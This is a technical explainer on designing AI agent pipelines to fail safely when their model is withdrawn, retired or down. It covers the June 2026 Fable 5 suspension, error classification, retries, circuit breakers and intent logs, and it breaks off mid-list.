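# How agent pipelines should fail when their underlying model is suddenly withdrawn

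## What an agent loses when its model is cut off

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by asking a language model what to do next and then doing it, for example by searching, booking, paying, editing files or sending email. The model usually runs on the computers of the company that sells access to it. That company can end the access, and so can a government with authority over the company. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this happened to two Claude models on 12 June 2026. An agent that loses its model in the middle of a task leaves the work unfinished, perhaps with a flight paid for but no hotel booked.

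A *withdrawal* is the loss of a model by somebody's decision, with no known return date. An *outage* is a loss caused by a technical fault, and it usually ends within minutes or hours. Waiting is a sensible response to an outage but a poor one to a withdrawal, because airlines, hotels and banks keep applying their deadlines to whatever the agent has already done.

### The agent loop

An *agent pipeline* consists of a model and a *runtime*, the ordinary code that calls the model, executes tools and keeps records. A tool is any operation the runtime offers to the model, such as a database query or a booking. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the exchange between model and runtime, in which "the model never runs anything on its own." The runtime sends the user's instruction and a list of tools. The model returns either a final answer or a structured request that names a tool and supplies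 its arguments. If the model requests a tool, the runtime runs the operation, appends the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. This repeats until the model replies without a tool request.

Anthropic runs a few tools itself, including web search, page fetching and code execution, and one request can trigger several of them before the customer receives any reply. Bookings and payments normally go through the customer's own code.

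Suppose a traveller asks an agent to arrange a trip (the prices are invented). The agent books a $420 flight, which the airline will cancel for free within 24 hours, and a $300 hotel with a $40 cancellation fee. It still has to book a rental car and then email the traveller a confirmation. If the model requests one tool at a time, the job takes five model calls, one for each of the four actions and one for the closing message.

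No line of code contains that sequence. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi et al., 2026) uses a similar trip to explain why this matters. Many agents follow a pattern called ReAct, for "reason and act", in which the model picks one activity and sees the result before picking the next. A developer writing recovery code in advance would therefore have to foresee every path the agent might take. After the hotel booking, the runtime has only a conversation from which a model would probably infer that renting a car comes next.

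### Three places where state lives

"State" here means whatever a later step depends on. An agent's state is spread across the model's context, the runtime's records and outside systems.

The context is the text the model works from, including the instruction, earlier replies and tool results. It usually survives the model's withdrawal. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface as stateless by default, which means the caller sends the full conversation history with every request and therefore holds a copy. An optional feature, still in beta, keeps the conversation on Anthropic's side instead. A conversation stored that way expires five minutes after its last request, so a pipeline that relies on the feature needs its own copy.

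The model's reasoning is harder to keep. Anthropic encrypts Claude's "thinking blocks", the passages in which the model works towards a reply, to stop competitors from training their systems on them. The runtime stores these blocks and returns them unchanged, but cannot read them. Suppose the model chose a hotel because it is next to a car rental desk, but never said so in its visible text. The booking survives, but the runtime cannot recover the reason for it. *StateM* (2026), which describes a tool for recording an agent's progress outside the model, lists hidden model context among the things the tool's records cannot restore.

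The runtime's own records include confirmation numbers, prices, finished steps and the credentials for each outside service. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep state between sessions, also includes permissions, audit trails and lists of open commitments in this category, and gives a partially completed purchase as one example. The survey found that researchers have worked more on storing and retrieving such state than on recovering it after something goes wrong.

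A change that the agent makes in a system outside the pipeline is an *external effect*, and the runtime cannot reverse it by managing its own files. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats each component that has its own state, such as the conversation or the working files, as a process with a local state *s*ᵢ. Together the local states form the internal state *S* = (*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ). The outside world, *W*, includes mailboxes, payment systems and remote databases. When a runtime restores an old copy of *S* at time *t*, *W* remains as it is at *t*.

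In this scheme, the model's decisions are events that move *S* and *W* from one state to the next. A withdrawal stops new decisions but changes neither *S* nor *W*, whereas a crash damages *S* itself.

| Where state lives | In the travel example | If the model is withdrawn | If the runtime crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's context | Instruction, tool requests, results, reasoning | Visible text remains in the runtime's copy; encrypted reasoning stays unreadable | Only what the runtime had saved remains |
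| Runtime's records | Confirmation numbers, prices, finished steps | Intact | Only what had reached durable storage remains |
| Outside systems | Flight and hotel bookings | Unchanged, with deadlines still running | The same, possibly with a booking that the records lack |

### Half a trip

For decades, databases have handled half-finished work with *transactions*, groups of changes that either all take effect or none do. This property, called *atomicity*, ensures that a bank transfer never takes money out of one account without putting it in the other. *Consistency* is a separate property, which means that the data satisfy the rules their owner has set, such as that no room is booked twice for the same night.

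An agent that books travel cannot simply use the database's method. According to Perera and colleagues, engineers extended transactions across several systems, but long-running ones caused severe slowdowns, or cascades in which undoing one piece of work meant undoing others. A simpler obstacle is that the airline finalises its booking when the request arrives, whatever the hotel does later, and neither company takes part in a joint transaction run by a stranger's agent. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), whose *Atomix* runtime adds transaction-like handling to agent tools, concede that nothing above the tools can make unrelated services act as one.

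Mohammadi and colleagues sort effects into *effect classes* by whether a later action can undo them and whether the runtime can delay them. A *reversible* effect, such as a database edit or a refundable purchase, can be undone by a second action (its *compensation*), sometimes at a price. A *bufferable* effect, such as a change to a local file, is one that the runtime can prepare privately and then apply or discard. An *irreversible* effect, such as an email, a money transfer or a physical action, cannot be undone, so the runtime can influence it only before it happens.

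In the example, the hotel booking is reversible for $40 and the email is irreversible. The flight can be cancelled for free today, but it may no longer be reversible tomorrow. An effect class can therefore expire, so the runtime needs to record the expiry time along with the class.

An interrupted booking can also violate atomicity without violating consistency. A flight and a hotel without a car violate atomicity because two of the four steps are missing. Whether they violate consistency depends on whether the traveller can still use them. The trip still works if a train runs from the airport to the hotel, but if the hotel is forty miles up a mountain road, the traveller has spent $720 on bookings they can't use.

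### Case A: the model disappears, the runtime keeps working

In Case A, the model becomes unavailable just after the hotel booking. The runtime sends the conversation back to the model for the third decision and receives an error.

When its model is withdrawn, an agent keeps its running process and memory, both of which it would lose in a classic crash. During the June withdrawal, Willison (2026) was running a short script that called one of the two models about once a minute. Its log contains the last successful reply, the time of the failed 37th call and the full text of the error. Without the model, the surrounding code can still record events, raise an alarm, or cancel a hotel room if someone has already written the rule for doing so.

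Case A has another advantage over a crash. Because the runtime carries out the actions, losing the model does not interrupt a booking. If access ends while the hotel's computer is still processing the request, the runtime waits for the reply as usual, and it has both confirmation numbers before its next model call fails. Tools that the provider runs are an exception, since a request that fails partway may leave no record of what they had done, though searches and page fetches rarely leave anything to clean up.

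So the list of what exists is complete, and the cost of cancelling is easy to calculate. Cancelling both bookings within the airline's 24 hours costs $40 and returns $680. After that, cancelling could cost up to $460. But without the model, the pipeline can no longer judge whether cancelling is the right decision.

A withdrawal is worse than a crash because restarting the failed program doesn't fix it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, which describes the company's own service for running agents, shows how well restarting can work after a crash. The service keeps a session's log outside the loop, so when the loop crashes, a new copy reads the log and resumes from the last event. But the new copy has to call the model to continue the task, so if the model has been withdrawn, even a flawless restart ends in the same error.

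Agent designs also tend to rely on the model to handle errors. In the same Anthropic service, when the container running the agent's code dies, the loop reports this to Claude as a failed tool call, and Claude decides whether to try again. Perera and colleagues built their recovery system partly because they distrust this approach. Their system uses ordinary code to roll back actions from a log, but it first prompts a model to look for an alternative to the failed tool. A pipeline that loses its model therefore loses both its planner and much of its ability to handle errors.

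*Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) compared two kinds of interruption. In the first, the connection failed but the agent kept its state, and being able to resume the same call was enough for recovery. Without that ability, recovery failed in all 72 matched pairs of runs. In the second, the process lost its state, and recovery depended just as completely on state stored elsewhere. The results are this clear because the test was built around these two remedies, and the paper does not present either as a cure for failures in general. Withdrawal of the model is a third condition, because a pipeline can have a resumable call and all its state and still have nothing to choose the next step.

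### Case B: the runtime crashes as well

Case B is worse. The flight is booked and the hotel request has been sent, but the runtime crashes before any reply arrives. The model is gone too, so nobody can restart the agent to resolve the hotel booking.

The request may never have left the machine, the hotel may have had no rooms, or the hotel may have booked one, charged $300 and sent a confirmation to a process that no longer existed. The traveller can't tell these cases apart. If the restarted runtime assumes the booking failed and tries again, the traveller may end up with two rooms and $600 in charges, plus $40 to cancel one. If it assumes the booking succeeded, the traveller may arrive to find no room. *ElephantAgent* (2026), a system for protecting an agent's saved state, lists the first error among its limitations: if a crash comes after an external effect but before it is recorded,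 resending the request can duplicate the effect.

What a restarted runtime can conclude about an action depends on what it recorded before the crash. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the layer beneath an agent, distinguishes three cases. If the runtime always records an action before attempting it and finds no record, the action never began. If there is a record and the runtime can certify that it had not started sending the request, it can safely abandon the action. If sending may have begun, the outcome stays unknown until the other side supplies evidence, such as a receipt. A timeout, the death of the process, or a lack of reply from the hotel never counts as such evidence.

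In the notation of Wu and colleagues, *S* and *W* now come from different moments in Case B. The runtime's records stop before or during the hotel request, while the hotel's database has since changed. In Case A the records and the world still agree, so whoever takes over can start by deciding what to do, but in Case B they first have to find out what happened.

### Agents that run on the provider's platform

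In both cases the customer owns the runtime, but increasingly the provider does. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) contrasts customers who build their own loop with those who use Anthropic's hosted service, where Anthropic runs the loop and stores each session's event history, working files and outputs on its servers. The service can also keep the credentials for outside tools in a vault. This setup probably survives an ordinary crash better than what most teams would build themselves.

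It handles a withdrawal less well. When a model request fails for good, according to Anthropic's *List Events*, the current turn may end, in which case the service discards any queued inputs and the session goes idle. The session may also terminate. The customer can still fetch the history. But Anthropic's *Session operations* specifies that a session's model cannot change once the session exists, so the half-booked trip cannot continue in the same session under another model. Someone has to read the old events and open a new session.

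Losing one model while the platform stays available is the mild case. If the provider closes the customer's account, or an order covers the whole service, the model, the loop, the log and the stored credentials all become unreachable together. Customers who run the tools on their own machines may have logs of what those tools did, although the loop itself still runs at Anthropic. Without such logs, or a copy of the events made beforehand, the surviving evidence of the trip would be two confirmation emails from the airline and the hotel, and a card statement showing $720.

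## Recognising that the model is gone

When a model call fails, the runtime first has to determine whether the cause is an outage or a withdrawal. Errors are rarely labelled as either, so the runtime must infer the cause from the error code, its own recent calls and whatever the provider has published.

### The withdrawal of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 went only to a small group of partners in defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, at 5:21pm Eastern time, Anthropic received a US government directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) that the Commerce Department had used its export-control powers.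 According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the directive followed a report by Amazon researchers on a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its other models running.

Access lasted a few hours after the directive. IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), a monitoring service's copy of Anthropic's status notice, gives the posting time as 00:50 UTC on 13 June (8:50pm Eastern). At 9:01pm Willison could still use Fable 5 in the claude.ai chat app and in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Willison's test script got its last API reply just before 9:58pm and failed at 9:59pm, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the directive and 69 minutes after the status notice. Other callers may have lost access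 at different times. A runtime that watched the status page would have had about an hour to stop its work cleanly, unless it filtered out minor incidents, since the copy lists the notice's severity as "Minor".

The error Willison received had the HTTP status 404, the type "not_found_error" and a message for human readers. The message said that Fable 5 was not available, recommended Opus 4.8, an older Claude model, and linked to Anthropic's statement. In its list of API errors, Anthropic defines 404 as a missing resource and advises callers to check the path and identifiers in their request. A misspelt model name would presumably produce the same code. Only the message and its link showed that the model had been withdrawn.

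The status notice contained little more than its title and the same link, so it doesn't show what happened in sessions already under way. An API pipeline sends a new request for every decision, so one in the middle of a task would have received the 404 at its next model call. New sessions in Anthropic's own apps instead fell back to the user's default model or to Opus 4.8, according to *Fable 5 launched, then the US government suspended it* (2026), an issue of the newsletter *This week in Claude*.

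Customers of companies that resell or build on Claude also lost access. Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud service, AWS, to revoke both models for all users in all regions, according to the notice copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). In *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*, Vercel warned customers that it did not know "if or when" access would return. The most detailed record from an agent product is *Duo* (2026), an incident ticket from the code-hosting company GitLab. Users who selected Fable 5 in GitLab's agent chat got an error, and error rates stayed high until engineers deployed a fix that removed the model from the service. Users then had to choose another model by hand.

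Customers complained mostly about lost capability. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described a letter in which more than a hundred technology and security executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the ban. They said the ban had taken the best models from people who defend computer systems and had unsettled the market. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director who now runs an advisory firm, said the halt would cut short an early period of security experiments.

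No public account appears to describe the withdrawal leaving an outside system half changed. GitLab's ticket and the gateway notices mention only errors. This is weak evidence that no such damage occurred, because error counters record failed model calls and don't distinguish a task abandoned after its second booking from one that never started. Fable 5 had also been on sale for only three days, so few companies can have trusted it with much.

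The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nineteen days after it was withdrawn. Some US organisations had already regained Mythos 5 after an approval on 26 June, while customers on the big cloud platforms had to wait for those platforms to restore access. Fable 5 came back with a new safety filter that Anthropic acknowledged flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, so a pipeline that had waited for it would have resumed with a model more likely to decline parts of its work.

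### Outages

On 3 September 2026 Claude, ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot made by xAI, were in trouble simultaneously for about an hour, and Google's Gemini failed for part of that time. Monitor's *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), an article in a Slovenian computer magazine, gives these times:

| Service | Trouble began (Slovenian time) | Trouble ended | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
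| Claude | 15:23 | 18:16 | 2 h 53 min |
| Grok | 15:45 | about 17:45 | about 2 h |
| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) | 16:43 | 18:55 | 2 h 12 min |
| Gemini | 16:45 | 17:15 | 30 min |

Monitor describes Claude as slow and OpenAI's products as slow and unstable. This kind of failure is harder for a program to recognise than a 404 error, because some calls succeed, some time out and some return a server error. Monitor names no common cause for the four failures.

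Status pages helped less than they had in June. Monitor wrote that neither xAI nor Google officially reported a problem. Lyon (2026), in *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage*, found confirmation of the Grok trouble on xAI's status page, so Monitor was probably wrong about xAI. Both agree on Google, whose page showed no incident while users sent hundreds of complaints to the tracking site Downdetector. A runtime can treat a posted incident as evidence of trouble, but it shouldn't assume a model is working just because the status page shows no incident.

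Most outages are shorter. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) records 43 minutes of elevated errors on 6 June, and Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) records 42 minutes on 17 June. The second outage affected the model Anthropic had recommended as the replacement for Fable 5, which was still withdrawn at the time. A pipeline can therefore face an outage and a withdrawal at once, so it needs to track each model separately.

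A technical fault can also look like a withdrawal. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across Fable 5* (2026) reports that users of claude.ai could not select Fable 5 on 17 July. After the government order in June, a user might well have suspected another, but Anthropic resolved the incident in 71 minutes.

### Retirements and customer cut-offs

Providers also retire old models on a schedule. Anthropic promises in *Model deprecations* to give at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Requests to the model fail once it is retired. On 14 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 on 15 June. That date fell three days after the withdrawal, so some customers had models missing for two unrelated reasons in the same week.

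Sixty days is ample time for a chatbot that somebody maintains, but it can be too little for a workflow that runs once a quarter. The automation company Make warned in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that existing workflows using the two deprecated models would fail when they next ran, which for a rarely used workflow might be months later. A long task has a similar problem if it pauses for a person's approval and resumes after the retirement date.

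Notice periods and signals also depend on where a customer buys the model. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, gives 14 days' notice and then returns a 404 with the words "Model not found". If a model's maker has given short notice, Databricks, which hosts other companies' models, sometimes redirects requests to a similar model for a while before letting them fail. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they operate. A runtime should therefore store the retirement dates for the platform it uses and check them before starting a long task.

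A model's name can also stay valid while the model behind it changes. OM Concepts' *Plan for the model going away* (2026), a small company's guide, calls this "alias drift". It happens when a pipeline requests a general name, such as "the latest version", and the provider points that name at a new release. No error occurs, and the first sign may be a confused customer. Requesting a dated version avoids this, but the pipeline will get an error on the day the provider retires that version.

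A published retirement date does not protect against a withdrawal. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists the model's retirement date as no sooner than 9 June 2027, a year after its release. That date limits Anthropic's own plans, and the government's order in June 2026 was unrelated to those plans.

A provider can also end access for a single customer. Anthropic's error list gives a 401 for a revoked key and a 403 for a missing permission. The company's status page would probably not report the problem, because the service itself is still working.

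A customer that loses access to a model may be supplying it to others. LLM Gateway, for example, forwards its customers' requests to many providers. According to its undated notice, *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended*, it paused Fable 5 on every route while it worked through "a usage-policy matter" with Anthropic. The gateway imposed the pause itself, so this is not a clear example of a provider cutting off a customer, but the gateway's own customers still lost the model over a dispute they weren't part of. They also received a different signal from Anthropic's. Requests returned HTTP 410, the web's code for something permanently gone, although the gateway called the suspension temporary.

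### A single declined request

Sometimes the provider blocks a single request while the model is still available. Anthropic runs *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that look for harmful content, alongside its recent models. When a classifier blocks a request, the caller receives HTTP status 200, the code for success, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. The only sign of the block is that the *stop reason*, a field that records why the reply ended, is set to "refusal".

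The basic agent loop treats a reply without a tool request as the end of the task. If the model's withdrawal produces a successful reply with no tool request, a runtime that checks only for error codes would mark the trip as finished with a flight and a hotel but no car. The runtime has to check the stop reason of every reply before it marks the task as done.

A passage on a hotel's website could trigger a block even if the traveller typed nothing suspicious. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including search results, files and material from connected services. The runtime sends the whole conversation with each request, so the passage would still be there on the next attempt, and retrying on the same model will probably fail again. Retrying can also cost money, because Anthropic charges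 for some categories of refusal even when they produce no output.

Other software may report the signal under another name. Inspect, a testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports the same stop reason as "content_filter", according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*. Anthropic also lists two forms of refusal that don't come from a classifier, a 400 error for input that fails a validation check and an ordinary text reply in which the model itself declines. The text reply contains no code that a program could check.

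A block can also lead to a change of model. If an API customer sets the "fallbacks" parameter, the API runs a refused request on another Claude model and returns that model's answer. The reply names the model that produced it and includes a marker where the switch happened. For about an hour afterwards, however, the API may send later turns directly to the substitute, and those replies contain no marker. The runtime should therefore compare the model named in each reply with the one it requested. Anthropic's own apps switch models after a block by default, and the conversation stays on the substitute until the user changes it back.

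How often another model answers in place of the requested one depends on the work. The blogger rentierdigital logged 42 requests to Fable 5 over four days and found that another model had answered 29 of them. Sessions that touched authentication triggered the switch, while writing and planning sessions never did. The log shows that a model the owner did not choose can answer most of a pipeline's requests, though one person's log can't establish a general rate.

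This kind of fallback does not prepare a team for a withdrawal, because the API parameter reacts only to refusals by a classifier, and other failures come back to the caller unchanged. Claude Code has a separate setting for models that are overloaded or unavailable. Classmethod's *I investigated the fallback model settings (fallbackModel) in Claude Code* explains the difference.

### Sorting the errors

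After a failed call, the runtime should first determine whether an identical request could succeed later without intervention. Anthropic's listed error codes for the Claude API sort roughly as follows. The 410 comes from LLM Gateway.

| Signal | Usual meaning | What the runtime should do |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped connection, 500, 504 or 529 | Fault, timeout or overload | Retry with increasing delays |
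| 429 with a "retry-after" header | Too many requests | Wait for the stated time |
| 429 without that header | Possibly the monthly spending cap | Stop and alert the account's owner |
| 400 or 413 | Faulty or oversized request; a 400 can also mean a spending limit | Do not resend it unchanged |
| 401, 402 or 403 | Problem with the key, billing or permissions | Try another authorised key, or alert a person |
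| 404 or 410 | Wrong name, or a retired or withdrawn model | Mark the model as unavailable |
| 200 with the stop reason "refusal" | Blocked by a classifier | Discard partial output and do not repeat the request on this model |
| 200 with another model's name | Automatic switch | Record which model answered |

A program can't tell from a 429 status code alone whether a retry will soon succeed. Most rate limits clear within a short time, but an account that has reached its monthly cap keeps getting 429s until access resumes. A program that retries every 429 would keep sending failed requests until then.

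A 404 error also needs checking, because the problem may be with the user's account rather than the model. If an error explicitly identifies a model as unknown, missing or retired, OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, goes straight to the next model on its list. If a "not found" reply is ambiguous, it first tries the user's other credentials for the same provider.

The runtime can use its call history to rule out a misspelt model name. If the name worked a minute ago and now returns a 404, the model has probably been withdrawn or retired, or the account has lost permission to use it. The runtime can then send a small request to a different model with the same key. If that request succeeds, the account is fine and only the one model is missing. If it returns a 401, the key is the problem. If requests to both models time out, the provider is probably having an outage.

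On the evening of 12 June, this test could have misled a runtime that tried it only once. IsDown's incident list shows elevated errors on Opus 4.8 from 02:03 UTC, four minutes after Willison's first failure, but gives no cause. Customers switching from Fable 5 may have caused them, although Opus 4.8 had had similar trouble earlier that week. If its single test call failed, a runtime might have classed all of Claude as down and waited for a recovery that was not coming. Repeating the test, or trying two other models, makes that mistake less likely.

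### Retrying without making things worse

The usual way to handle errors that may clear on their own is to retry using *exponential backoff with jitter*. The runtime sets a base delay *b* and a maximum delay *c*. Before retry number *n*, counting from zero, it waits a random time between 0 and the smaller of *c* and *b* × 2ⁿ. The doubling gives the service more time to recover after each failure.

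Jitter, the random part of the delay, keeps agents from all retrying at the same time. If a thousand agents lost the model in the same second, without jitter they would all retry one second later, then again two seconds after that, and so on. Each wave could overload a service that was just recovering.

A pipeline should limit its retries. Claude Code stops after ten, according to Anthropic's guide to its error messages. If the wait starts at one second and doubles up to a ceiling of 60 seconds, ten retries take at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 4 × 60 = 303 seconds, plus the time the calls take. With random waits, the average total wait is half that, about two and a half minutes. This is long enough to outlast a brief overload but not a 42-minute outage.

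Retry limits also multiply when several layers each retry. Anthropic's client libraries retry transient errors twice by default, so one call can send up to three requests. If the customer's code wraps that call in a loop of five attempts, a single decision can generate fifteen requests. It is better to set the limit in one layer and switch retries off in the others.

Retrying does not help when a model has been withdrawn. *I Checked Why Claude Fable 5 Was Suspended 4 Days After Launch* (2026), by tokenmixai, gives an example of this mistake, a loop that tries Fable 5 five times and pauses for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds. Each task waits 31 seconds and gets nothing. For a product with a thousand agent runs a day, that adds up to more than eight hours of waiting. A program that kept calling once a minute until the end of June would have collected about 26,000 errors.

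The larger costs come from stalled work. By tokenmixai's estimate, a typical long request cost about $2 on Fable 5 and $1 on Opus 4.8, so two hours of an engineer's time repairing the routing would cost far more than any difference in price. The author works for a company that sells model routing and has an interest in the advice, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on that interest. In the travel example, the retries could also outlast the airline's free cancellation period. Retries should therefore stop well before the earliest external deadline, whatever the error code.

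### The circuit breaker

A retry limit applies to one call. The next call, or the next agent, starts again from zero and has to discover the same failure. A *circuit breaker* prevents this by keeping a shared record of whether a service is working. It has three states:

- **Closed.** Requests go through as normal, and the runtime counts successes and failures.
- **Open.** After too many failures, the runtime stops sending requests and returns an error to its own code at once.
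- **Half-open.** After a pause, the runtime lets one test request through. If it succeeds, the breaker closes. If it fails, the breaker opens again and the pause starts over.

AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* gives example thresholds for agents, though it stresses that the right values depend on the service. The circuit breaker opens when half of all requests fail within a 60-second window, or after five timeouts in a row, and it allows a test request every 30 seconds. AWS calls the breaker's states healthy, degraded and open. It recommends keeping the state in a fast data store that every agent can read, so that when one agent detects a failure, the others don't have to detect it themselves.

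Circuit breaker settings need adjusting for language models. By default, Claude Code waits up to ten minutes before it gives up on a request. Five timeouts in a row could therefore take 50 minutes, and the whole outage of 17 June would have been over before the breaker opened. A shorter deadline for the first piece of a reply fixes this. When traffic is low, the breaker can instead open too easily. An agent that calls the model once a minute has one request in the breaker's 60-second window, so a single dropped connection counts as a failure rate of 100 per cent. The breaker should require a minimum number of calls before it applies the percentage threshold, or pool the calls of many agents.

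The circuit breaker should open at the first error that clearly identifies the model as missing, because four more failures would add no information. After that, a test every hour would be enough, or none until a person re-enables the model. Testing every 30 seconds would have meant about 52,000 requests over the eighteen days from the evening of 12 June.

The breaker should also cover a single model rather than the whole provider. In June, a breaker for all of Anthropic would have blocked Opus 4.8, the nearest working substitute, along with Fable 5.

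Before closing the breaker again, tokenmixai proposes waiting for both an official notice that the incident is over and a successful test from the customer's own account. The notice alone is not enough. Netlify, a web-hosting company that offers Claude through its own gateway, opened an incident for Fable 5 on 13 June. According to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026), it marked the incident "resolved" on 15 June, sixteen days before the model returned. The test request should be harmless, such as a greeting with no tools attached. If the runtime sent the traveller's stored conversation instead, the model might respond with a request to book the car before anyone had checked whether the trip still made sense.

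### Replies cut off partway

A model can also disappear partway through a reply. Many pipelines use *streaming*, in which the provider sends the reply piece by piece as the model produces it. The provider sends the HTTP status first, so the pipeline has already received a 200 when an error occurs mid-stream. *Messages API errors*, from the documentation of the AI platform Kindo, explains that the server can't change the status at that point and must send the error as an event inside the stream. Google's Gemini API works similarly, and can send the error code "not_found" mid-stream.

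The runtime therefore needs a positive sign that a reply is complete. In the Claude API, that sign is the stop reason. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* explains that it is empty when a stream begins and gets its value near the end. If a stream ends without a stop reason, the reply is unfinished, whatever the HTTP status. The value "max_tokens" means the reply hit its length limit and may have stopped in the middle of a tool request.

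A runtime must never execute an incomplete tool request. Suppose the model is ordering the rental car for 12 days, and the stream breaks after the first digit. The runtime has received a request for a 1-day rental, without its closing bracket. A strict parser rejects this, but a lenient one, which programmers sometimes use to repair model output, adds the bracket, and the runtime books the wrong rental. When a reply has only hit its length limit, Anthropic advises sending the request again with a higher limit. If the model is gone, the runtime should keep the fragment as evidence of what the model was about to do, and do nothing more with it.

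A broken reply is harder to judge when it contains complete tool requests. According to Anthropic's guide, if the connection fails after Claude has finished a tool request, Claude Code runs the finished requests, discards the unfinished last block and continues from the results. It does not ask for the reply again, because a second reply could contain the same request and the action would happen twice.

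After a classifier has stopped a reply, the advice reverses. *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard partial output as incomplete, and to drop from the conversation any requests for the customer's own tools made before a switch of model. The probable reason is that the substitute model may well repeat those requests, because in a streamed reply the API passes on only the text that the first model had written. A runtime that starts each tool as soon as its request is complete could then run both requests and, for example, rent two cars. Waiting for the stop reason before starting anything with an external effect prevents this but adds a short delay.

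Claude Code's approach is also incomplete if the model has been withdrawn. It can run the finished requests, but continuing from the results takes another model call, which will fail. Looking up a train timetable does no harm, but booking a car may leave somebody with one more booking to cancel, because no model will follow it up.

Opening the circuit breaker should stop new model calls but let running tools finish, since a hotel booking that has already been sent does not depend on the model. If the runtime shuts down the whole task at the first 404, it may drop the connection to the hotel seconds before the confirmation arrives, leaving it unclear whether the booking went through. According to OpenClaw's documentation, its recovery procedure has the agent inspect interrupted actions before deciding whether to repeat them. This is sound practice, but it requires a working model. Without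 one, ordinary code has to wait for the hotel's answer, or look up the reservation if no answer comes, and store the confirmation number for whoever takes over.

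## Recording every action before it is taken

Ordinary code can look up the hotel reservation only if it has a record that the agent tried to make one. In Case B, where the runtime crashes too, that record must be on disk before the runtime sends the request. The runtime therefore keeps an *intent log*, where it writes down each action before attempting it and adds the outcome afterwards. Anyone who later undoes, resumes or takes over the trip starts from this log.

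Databases use a similar method called *write-ahead logging*. The database writes a description of each change to a log, then makes the change. After a crash, it reads the log and finishes or reverses any incomplete changes. An agent's runtime can also record each action before taking it, but it cannot finish or reverse a hotel booking with the log alone, because it does not control the hotel's database.

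### The algorithm

For every action with an external effect, the runtime follows four steps:

1. Write an entry with the full request and the state "pending", and wait until it is on disk.
2. Change the state to "sending", wait again, and send the request.
3. Save the reply in the entry.
4. Mark the entry "complete", or "failed" if the reply was a definite refusal.

If no usable reply arrives, the runtime marks the entry "unknown".

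Waiting for confirmation that a log entry has been written to disk matters because operating systems often hold new data in memory for a while, where a power failure would erase it. Even a confirmed write may not be safe. Arslan warns in *Janus* (2026) that the virtual disk of Docker Desktop, a common tool for running software in containers, may acknowledge a write it has not made. If a runtime logs an action only after taking it, a crash between the two steps leaves no record of the action when somebody needs one.

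*Agent libOS* ties permissions to the same steps. Its runtime reserves any one-time approval when it writes the entry, then checks again that the approval is still valid just before sending. If the outcome is unknown, the approval counts as used, so an automatic retry cannot reuse it.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, measured what such a log contributes by crashing an agent runtime at chosen points. The runtime recovered in all 300 matched runs with the log and in 200 of the 300 without it. The log helped, as expected from database practice, but the exact gap means little because removing the log switched off four related functions at once and all the runs came from 24 constructed cases.

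### Case B, step by step

The table shows what a restarted runtime finds, depending on when the crash came.

| Moment of the crash | State in the log | At the hotel | What the runtime can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the entry reaches the disk | No entry | No booking | The action never began |
| Before the state changes to "sending" | Pending | No booking | It can safely abandon the action |
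| Before the request reaches the hotel | Sending | No booking | Unknown |
| After the hotel books, before the reply arrives | Sending | One room | Unknown |
| After the reply arrives, before the runtime saves it | Sending | One room | Unknown |
| After the runtime saves the reply | Result saved | One room | The room exists, and here is its confirmation number |

Three different sequences of events leave the same status in the log. The hotel's database and the runtime's log are separate, and no single write updates both, so the booking always exists before the log confirms it. Marking the booking complete before sending it wouldn't help, because a crash between the two steps would leave a completed entry for a booking that was never made.

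The same uncertainty can arise without a crash. *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (2026) describes an incident on 1 May 2026 in which an agent service received a request and started a rebalancing run, but a proxy between the sender and the service returned a 502 error. The sender sent the identical request again eight seconds later. The developers fixed the problem by keeping a record of each request for 30 seconds and answering repeats with the original response.

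### Why the caller cannot close the gap

When the outcome is unknown, the runtime's policy on resending determines what the traveller can count on:

- *At-most-once* execution means never resending. The traveller won't get two rooms but may get none.
- *At-least-once* execution means resending until a reply arrives. The traveller gets a room if one is free, and possibly two.
- *Exactly-once* execution means one room, whatever messages or machines fail along the way.

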